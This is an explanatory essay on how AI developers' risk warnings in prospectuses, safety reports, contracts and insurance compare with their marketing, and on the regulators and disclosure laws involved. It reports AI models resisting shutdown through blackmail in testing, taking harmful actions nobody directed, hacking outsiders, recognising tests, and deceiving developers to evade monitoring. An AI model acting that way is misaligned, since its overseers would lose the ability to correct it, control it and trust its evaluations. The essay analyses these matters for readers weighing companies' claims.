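Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's prospectus. By the count in Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), they take up about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and sold shares in June. Page totals depend on what is included (the Los Angeles Times counts 318 for Anthropic), but the difference between the two prospectuses is too large for that to matter much.

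The State of AI, a small website, comes close to concluding that Anthropic is twice as candid. It argues that talk of existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic for five years and had helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer, but that in a prospectus the same talk becomes a legal representation of what management believes could go wrong. This argument has considerable merit, because the company, its directors and its banks can all face claims if the text is wrong, so each has a reason to check it. Still, it doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic is twice as candid or twice as dangerous.

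But investors can sue a company more easily for understating a danger than for exaggerating it, because exaggeration tends to lower the price they pay for shares and so usually does them no financial harm. The exception is a danger that also makes the product seem more capable. If a company wrongly warned that its model could break into any bank, investors who paid more because of that supposed skill could claim that the company had misled them. Investors can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic hasn't invented abilities or knowingly hidden major dangers, but less confident that every danger it lists worries someone at the company.

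The list grows because a warning costs little to add and could prevent very large claims. Suppose a lawyer is considering a paragraph about a harm that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring while buyers can still sue. If it occurs and the paragraph is missing, the claims could come to $5 billion, so the paragraph saves the company $5 million on average. Writing it costs a few thousand dollars. The lawyer should include it, and a hundred more like it, even if nobody at the company worries about these harms. The only real drawbacks are that a long list may put off some buyers and that a judge may give little weight to generic warnings.

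The contents of the list fit this account. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts the section at more than 70,000 words, or about 800 per factor. The risks include chip factories in Taiwan and local opposition to data centres. One passage discusses how the business would be affected if governments came to regard Claude as sentient, and lists "digital slavery" among the questions that would arise. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

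SpaceX's risk section is also hard to compare with Anthropic's on length, because it is shorter but has to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. A prospectus from OpenAI, whose business is much more like Anthropic's, would be a better comparison. Still, the risk factors in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus (starting on page 27), show that a short section can be specific. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that the company named two settings of xAI's chatbot, "Spicy" and "Unhinged", as sources of risk, so an investor knows which product to look at.

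### What Anthropic told investors about its models

The first of the 88 factors has the form that the Ninth Circuit's rule encourages. Anthropic wrote that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended or misaligned ways, including by "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". It cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomy can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This disclosure is valuable because it describes something that Anthropic's own product has already done and that the company can't blame on a hacker.

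When discussing misuse in its registration statement, Anthropic repeated the outline of the 2025 espionage campaign, including the approximate number of targets, NDTV Profit reports. The company had risked little by publishing those details in a blog post. It is now liable if they are materially wrong, even by accident, so they deserve somewhat more trust.

The blackmail passage is harder to judge. Anthropic warned that models could "resist shutdown" and engage in behaviour "resembling blackmail" to keep themselves running. IBTimes UK reads this as a statement about future systems and says Anthropic was not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. A year earlier, CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* had reported that Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in testing to avoid being shut down. A strict reader of the Facebook ruling might therefore object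 to "could". The objection is probably weak, because the test was staged with no real victim and Anthropic had publicised the result itself. If true, a sentence such as "one of our models did this in a test, and we have not seen it in ordinary use" would have been more useful.

The most informative passage may be one that Reuters found in a draft of the prospectus in September, in which Anthropic described its models' potential awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The word "potential" understates the evidence, because Anthropic had been reporting such awareness in its own models since 2025. But the admission has almost no promotional value, because it weakens every reassuring test result the company publishes, including those in its system cards. A firm that wanted only to look safe would have left it out. Anthropic added that it might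 discover some abilities only after release, when they had already caused a serious incident.

Two less dramatic passages also show what a company can disclose when it faces legal liability. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Investors can use that information because uninsured losses would fall on the company they partly own. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months. The estimate is embarrassing, is stated as a share of revenue, and suggests that the company was being paid by people it says it tries to keep out. According to Mint, the figure probably includes revenue from other AI developers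 that trained their models on Claude's answers.

Reuters found that Anthropic's September draft contained no figure for safety spending, and Mint's long list of figures from the October filing doesn't include one. Anthropic did describe safety work as "resource-intensive" and acknowledged that it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Earlier in September, the company had announced that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

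That percentage can't be converted into a definite dollar amount. The Los Angeles Times reports nearly $9 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but much of this went to serving customers. If half of the total went to research and July was typical, the safety share, excluding salaries, would be about $270 million for the six months, or about $108 million if only a fifth went to research.

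SEC rules don't require companies to list safety spending separately, so the omission is not a legal fault. Readers can still infer something from it, because Anthropic had plainly calculated part of the figure. The company may have feared that rivals would learn too much from the total, or that critics would think it too small and shareholders too large.

### The prospectus beside the essays

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, two weeks before Reuters saw the draft prospectus. He had given figures for job losses in his CBS News interview the previous November. The prospectus is noticeably flatter than these statements.

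| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in public | What Anthropic wrote for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Amodei: within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents might take over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale"; no date |
| Extinction | Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher: a chance above 10% within a decade | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"; no probability |
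| Jobs | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude" |
| Pace | Amodei: the industry should slow down | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (September draft) |

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

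His complaint about grammar is fair. Anthropic's warning applies particularly to systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The sentence omits who would allow that autonomy, and an obvious candidate is Anthropic, which sells agents that work with little supervision. The company also wrote that concerns about such risks had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers". An investor learns that some people are worried, but not whether management is. SEC rules on plain English call for the active voice in risk factors. "We may release a system that we cannot control" would have met that standard and been much harder to skim past. However, the complaint doesn't fit the first risk factor, where the subject is "our models" and the harm has already happened.

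The missing numbers are weaker evidence that Anthropic was playing the danger down. The legal safe harbour for forecasts does not cover IPOs, so any figure carries legal risk. If the company had adopted Hubinger's 10% and a plaintiff later found an internal estimate of 25%, the lower figure would look like an understatement. If it had adopted Amodei's six to 12 months, it might have had to explain why its ten-year computing contracts made sense. Lawyers would have deleted the figures whether the company was candid or evasive. Hubinger's estimate was also a personal one, and Anthropic had no duty to endorse it.

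Anthropic also could not easily have left extinction out of the filing, even though, according to Reuters, few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause it. A researcher's resignation had put the risk in the news, so weeks before the public filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would phrase it. Anthropic's chief executive and staff were already on record about the risk, and omitting it would have given future plaintiffs an easy argument. The warning therefore adds little evidence of sincerity beyond what the essays had already provided.

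Legal liability also does little to test the warning. Section 11 claims expire at most three years after the offering, before most of a forecast about the next decade can be checked, and no one would survive an extinction to sue. Liability is a better test of statements about how the models have recently behaved, because a false one could be in court within months.

The investors' document is more informative than the essay about the pace of development. In the essay, Amodei argued for slowing down. In the September draft, Anthropic explained that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and Reuters notes that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared. Mowshowitz infers from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can increasingly build their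 successors. None of this proves the essay insincere, since a company can want a rule for everyone that it would not follow by itself. But a legislator who read only the essay would not learn how much of the company's income depends on there being no such rule.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this claim. The letter put the fault mainly on the test set-up, whereas the prospectus put the models' own behaviour first among 88 risks. The two accounts differ in emphasis but can be reconciled, because a model may behave in a misaligned way without having a misaligned goal.

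## How regulators and disclosure laws separate claims from marketing

People who buy a company's shares can sue it over its prospectus. Two federal agencies police AI claims more widely. The SEC brings cases against companies that mislead investors, including start-ups that have never listed, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against businesses that deceive their customers. Lawyers at both agencies compare a company's claim with a record of what its system did, often from the company's own files, so they don't have to judge how impressive the system is. New laws in California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to create many more such records, covering the dangers of their systems.

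### What the company's own messages showed

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders at restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that "non-intervention" rates were above 95%. But the version built on Presto's own technology only turned speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order.

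Presto got its 95% rate of orders without intervention by counting an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. If staff step in on five of 100 orders while remote workers enter all 100, the rate is 95% by Presto's definition and zero by the one most readers would assume. Presto had also described the system as "our technology" when every unit in use ran on another company's software.

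Executives knew that the figures could mislead. In January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC didn't have to prove intent, because it charged Presto under a section of the Securities Act that requires only negligence. Presto agreed to an order to stop breaking the law, without admitting or denying the findings. The D&O Diary notes that there was no civil penalty. The SEC said it had considered the company's finances and cooperation.

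The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious and still unproven. In February 2020 an investor asked him how often a purchase needed human involvement. Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the most important sites. The SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers were placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to him by message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* adds that he restricted access to the dashboard showing that rate and told staff the data was a trade secret.

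One investor had an employee try the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Nate's engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that workers prioritized orders from a "VIP" list of possible investors. A demonstration can show that a product delivers a result without showing whether software or people produced it.

The charges against Saniger include fraud under Rule 10b-5, which requires more than negligence, so the June message matters far more here than its equivalent did in the Presto case. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* called this the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. The law firm points out that settlements without admissions have left the limits of liability poorly defined.

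Delphia, an investment adviser, said it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI it described. Delphia had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 and corrected some of its statements, but then made more false ones, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. The rules for investment advisers forbid advertisements with any untrue statement of a material fact, and Delphia paid $225,000 to settle.

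### Whether the evidence came before the claim

The FTC prohibits false or misleading advertising claims. Its test is stricter than the SEC's in also requiring *substantiation*, which means a company must have reliable evidence for a factual claim when it makes it. A claim made without that evidence is unlawful even if it turns out to be true.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text found it to be 53% accurate, which is close to chance. The agency also alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries too. The 98% figure might therefore have been roughly right for academic writing, but Workado's customers wanted to check all sorts of text. Under the settlement, Workado can advertise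 the tool's accuracy only if it has competent evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence.

DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

An advertising industry body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), applies a similar test. Its decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read them. In September 2026 it reviewed Starkey's claim that its AI hearing aid gave "better hearing all around". Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) reports that over 40% of the people in Starkey's study had no preference between hearing aids, while NAD allows at most 20% for a claim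 that broad. Starkey agreed to change or drop the claim. NAD also said that a company using an AI tool to test its AI product must validate the tool for the particular claim. Developers who use one model to grade the safety of another would have trouble meeting that standard if they have never compared the grader with human graders.

To substantiate a safety claim such as "our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests", a developer would need to have tested the filter before making the claim, using requests like those that customers and attackers send.

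### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

The FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many involved claims made to other businesses, so a company can't assume that selling to professional buyers protects it from enforcement. The agency has also charged firms that only supplied others with misleading sales material.

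The SEC still has no disclosure rules specific to AI and applies its general ones, as Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) explains. In August 2026 it applied them to a start-up's revenue projections. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes how the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people while projecting revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. Its marketplace for AI models was still in testing in 2022 and never became commercially viable. The SEC alleged that the projections had no reasonable basis and that the founder should have known this. He agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly half of it as a penalty.

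The sums companies pay are often small compared with the losses. CFO Dive reports that the start-up Air AI took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses through deceptive marketing, but that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more. A company that expects to be insolvent before the FTC acts has little to fear from enforcement. Large firms bear more of the costs and can also expect private lawsuits. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

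Federal policy has narrowed the kinds of cases the FTC will bring. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government told the FTC to review past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burden innovation. The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta sees the agency moving away from burdensome legal theories but still pursuing false claims about what AI products can do.

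A policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 would treat a developer as deceptive if it steers a model away from accurate answers without telling users. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they promised the most reliable answer possible. Broad praise of a product could then become the standard for judging its behaviour. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* objects that the agency has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. The proposal was not final after comments closed on 31 July.

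### Three laws about danger

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act regulate what developers of the most powerful models say about risk. Developers can sign the EU law's code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
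| Published | A safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | A safety framework; a report with each new model | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent to authorities | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Under the code, the safety framework and a full safety report on each model, to the EU's AI Office |
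| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Under the code, two to 15 days depending on the harm |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management | Ban on materially false or misleading reports to the state | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission |
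| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish one, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The report it must also publish on each new model can be part of a system card, so a document that companies used to publish voluntarily can now put them in breach of the law. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why,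 and keep the full text for five years.

California's ban on false statements is unusually broad. It extends beyond the required reports, so it could apply to a launch post, an interview or an executive's essay. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The EU's penalty for misleading information applies to what a developer tells the Commission, and New York's covers at least what a developer reports to the state.

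SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human supervision, or escape from the control of the developer or user. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would therefore not cover false statements about lost jobs, biased decisions or ordinary fraud.

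The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Developers generally have to report an incident only if it involves a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A model that broke into another company's computers and caused modest damage would probably not qualify. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The public won't see individual reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals each year.

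Lawmakers weakened SB 53 as it went through the legislature. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. A single fine would hardly affect a company of that size, although the publicity might. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be almost $1 billion on the same revenue. California's law would stop applying if Congress pre-empted state AI laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

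SB 53 doesn't guarantee an ambitious safety framework, because it sets no standard for what the framework must contain. A developer breaks the law by failing to follow its own framework, so a vague one that promises little carries the least legal risk. In February 2026, for example, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it was complying with the law and that the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also act autonomously for long periods. They disagreed about the meaning of one passage that OpenAI had written, and clearer wording would have made the allegation much easier to confirm or dismiss.

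### When the safety report and the investor presentation disagree

Each compulsory report gives outsiders another document to compare with the company's advertising. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that if the two don't match, the company can be in breach of both an AI law and securities or consumer law.

Suppose a developer writes in its safety report that its filter missed nine of every 100 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack. In the same month, it tells investors that its safeguards "reliably block misuse across all our products". An investor who later loses money when an attack comes to light can use the miss rate as evidence that the claim was false, and the report's date as evidence that the company knew. Without the report, she would have needed a witness or an internal message like the ones at Presto and Nate.

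A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. The nine misses may come from an especially hard test, or the company may have improved the filter between the two documents. In an example from Pao and colleagues, a safety report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while the chief executive tells investors that the reporting covers all systems customers build on them. The mismatch comes from the word "all", and the law firm's partners advise companies to search their investor statements for it, along with "every", "global" and "fully". Readers could usefully do the same.

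The best example so far involves Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let key claims proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough to support claims that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind.

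Compulsory reports can also be false. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report about the accident to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. If a company misleads the regulator and the public in the same way, comparing what it told each of them will not reveal the deception.

The Michigan court also distinguished between two phrases that Cruise had treated as interchangeable. It held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would reasonably take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines the term. Pao and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer plain, non-technical language, which is harder to measure against a definition. That is sound legal advice but bad for readers, because a developer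 that follows it will put precise facts in its mandatory reports and keep its public statements vague. Vague wording in a launch post may therefore reflect legal caution rather than promotion, and the mandatory report is the better place to look for the facts.

Connecticut now requires large frontier developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of anonymous staff warnings about catastrophic risk. Outsiders will rarely see these summaries, but if a catastrophe later causes the share price to fall, investors could use them to argue that executives knew their public account was false.

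### When the error is about danger

Presto, Nate, Delphia and Workado all got into trouble for claiming an ability that, according to the authorities, their product lacked. It is less clear who would act against a company that exaggerated a danger. The closest case is probably Cox Media Group's "Active Listening". Cox used an alarming claim as a sales pitch, telling small businesses that it could use AI to pick out customers from conversations overheard by people's phones and televisions. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," its website said, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*. The service did not listen to any conversations, and Cox was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup.

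Cox and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The agency had said in May that the service would also have been illegal if it had worked as advertised, because consumers had not properly agreed to it. So a company can't defend a false claim by saying that the truth is less harmful. But the money goes to the businesses that paid for the service. People who read the website and worried that their televisions were spying on them get nothing, since the FTC's case was about customers who didn't get what they bought.

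An AI developer that put "our model can break into any bank" in its sales material, without evidence, would be in much the same position as Cox. The FTC would have a harder case if the claim appeared in an essay calling for new laws, because few readers would be deciding whether to buy anything, and US constitutional law protects statements about public policy more strongly than advertisements. Investors who overpaid could still sue, but they would struggle to prove that the claim had raised the share price.

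SB 53 may fill part of this gap. It bans false statements about catastrophic risk and does not limit the ban to statements that understate the risk. California's attorney general could in theory sue a developer for reporting that its model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon when the developer's own tests had found no such help. A forecast that AI agents might take over the internet within a year would be much harder to challenge, because the attorney general would have to show that it was unreasonable or made in bad faith. Officials are also unlikely to get much credit for suing a company for being too worried about public safety, and the exaggeration may not have an obvious victim.

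Investors and others can more easily punish a company for understating danger, because understatement more often has victims. Cruise faced a criminal case, a suspended permit and a lawsuit over one accident, but only after somebody had been hurt. SB 53 and the EU's rules allow a penalty for a misleading risk assessment before any accident happens, provided someone outside the company finds out it is misleading. Whistleblowers may be the most likely to reveal this, and SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

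The ban could also make companies say less about catastrophic risk. In a comment on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a reader argues that companies now have a reason to avoid the subject entirely, since silence in interviews and posts is safer than a statement that might turn out to be misleading. The good-faith exception should reduce that fear, and a large developer can't stay silent in the reports the law requires. But lawyers now have one more reason to cut an executive's warning from anything else the company says. If companies start to warn less in public, that alone would be poor evidence that they are less worried.

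## Signals in contracts and terms of use

Even if an AI developer cuts the warnings from its launch posts, it still has to settle in its contracts who pays when the product fails. Developers make agreements with customers, outside testers, employees and insurers. If a developer breaks a promise in one of these agreements, somebody usually has a legal claim against it, which is true of few promises in blog posts. But most of these agreements are secret, and the main exceptions are published terms of use and documents made public in lawsuits.

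### What customers agree to

Microsoft (2025) opened the consumer terms for its AI assistant by welcoming users to "your personal AI companion", but later wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". After users spotted the disclaimer in spring 2026, Microsoft called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days in the Bing search engine and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Microsoft had rewritten the terms in October 2025 and the earlier versions were milder, without the word "only".

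The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the disclaimer in Microsoft's consumer terms with the $30 a month that businesses pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The consumer terms don't cover that product unless a particular app says they do. Before comparing a disclaimer with an advertisement, readers should check that both concern the same product.

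The table compares clauses from two frontier developers. For individuals, it uses OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). For businesses, it uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products. OpenAI's business cap comes from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary.

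| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: who bears the risk | Use of outputs is "at your sole risk" | Use is "solely at your own risk" |
| Individuals: most they can recover | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| AI agents | "You are responsible for actions they take" | Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" |
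| Businesses: most they can recover | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees, except under an indemnity |
| Businesses: indemnity | Intellectual property claims over outputs | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and outputs |

Anthropic's consumer terms are harsher than OpenAI's because they exclude both direct and indirect losses and set a lower cap on liability. If an AI agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and quite possibly would recover nothing.

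A warranty disclaimer or liability cap in Anthropic's terms is probably very weak evidence of how much the company trusts its model, or of whether its risk disclosures are sincere or promotional. ConductAtlas' *Express Disclaimer of All Implied Warranties* finds such disclaimers in the terms of 292 of 352 platforms, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* finds caps in 285. If about four in five companies use a clause, sincere and promotional firms probably use it about equally often. The cap still matters to a buyer, because a hospital that pays Anthropic $600,000 a year and loses $40 million through the model's errors can normally recover no more than the $600,000.

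Narrower clauses are more informative, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. Regulation is a more likely reason than poor performance, because the wording closely follows the US statute that defines which software counts as a medical device. The clause shows what OpenAI has chosen not to offer as a medical device, but not how well the model would analyse scans or heart traces.

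The indemnities in the table are a real exception to "as is" terms. An indemnity here is a promise to cover a third party's legal claim against the customer. Anthropic will defend a paying business customer whom a third party sues over intellectual property, and its liability cap doesn't apply. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's Service terms contain such a promise about wrong answers or failed safeguards. Copyright owners were suing AI companies, and large customers may have refused to buy without protection, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the developers feel safer about copyright than about accuracy.

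OpenAI's indemnity excludes beta products and Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. An exclusion for a single feature is more informative than a blanket disclaimer. In this case, OpenAI presumably expects claims from people who recognise their own voice in the output. Readers can also watch for a product leaving beta, because OpenAI then accepts the cost of claims it previously excluded.

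A developer could also back its filter with the kind of guarantee Grossman proposed. Suppose it promised customers $10,000 each time a specified kind of attack got through. A developer expecting 20 such failures a year would expect to pay $200,000, and one expecting 2,000 would expect to pay $20 million. If the promise brought in $2 million of extra profit a year before these payments, only the developer with the better filter would gain by making it.

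### Agreements with outside testers

Customer terms also bind researchers who test a model without an invitation. OpenAI forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic has a similar rule. A researcher who tries to use prompts to get past a model's filter therefore breaches the contract unless the company has agreed to the test, and she may lose her account.

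Oracle's database licences have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's consent. The use restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms include no such ban, but they forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

Invited testers work under separate agreements that the public seldom sees, and the terms can affect how far readers can trust a result. Suppose a tester runs ten tests and the model fails three. If the company may delete findings, readers could see seven passes out of seven. If the company also chose the tests, it may have left out ones the model would have failed. A fair agreement would let the company remove working instructions for an attack but leave the tester free to publish its conclusions and say how much the company cut.

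METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. These conditions are a reason to give the report a little less weight than one METR could publish freely, though they aren't evidence that OpenAI changed a finding. Readers wouldn't have known to make that adjustment if METR hadn't disclosed the conditions.

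The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a more independent arrangement. The US military and outside cloud providers tested a new Claude model before the military used it. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests and only responded to feedback. The buyer therefore controlled what was tested, but the public did not see the results.

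### Agreements with staff

Employees usually know more than any tester, so their silence after leaving could be reassuring, provided they were free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed it to mention that it existed.

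Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

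Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its past agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

Such clauses matter to an audience because they make silence less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose a worried former employee has a 40% chance of speaking out if she is free to, but only a 5% chance if she could lose her equity by doing so. If five worried people leave and decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is about 8% if they are free to speak and 77% if their equity is at risk. Before 2024, outsiders who took the silence of OpenAI's former staff as a good sign were relying on very weak evidence without knowing it. Criticism from someone who had signed would have been unusually strong evidence that she meant it.

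Dropping a non-disparagement clause makes a company's own statements more credible, because more people are free to contradict them. But confidentiality clauses still bar staff from revealing trade secrets, which can include flaws in an unreleased model that are dangerous to the public. State law now protects some reports of danger, but mainly those that staff make to officials or inside the company.

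### What insurers exclude

Insurers have more reason than most to estimate a danger accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it and business if they exaggerate it. If an insurer charged $300,000 a year for $10 million of cover, and every claim were for the full amount, it would break even at a 3% yearly chance of a claim. Its own estimate is probably lower, because the premium also has to cover costs and profit.

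An insurer's refusal to cover AI is harder to interpret. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. An insurer might use the exclusion because it expects large losses, or because it has too little data to set a price. It may also fear that one flawed model will fail for thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers can cope with many separate accidents much more easily than with one that hits everybody, even if the expected loss is the same. Anthropic warns of this kind of loss in its prospectus, where it says that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

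Specialist insurance is more informative about a particular product. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system's performance falls far below the level measured at the start. To sell such a policy, an insurer has to test the system and risk its own money on the result. If a developer or customer can get one on ordinary terms, that is better evidence of reliability than a disclaimer or a boast, although outsiders rarely see the price or the exclusions.

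### Anthropic and the Pentagon

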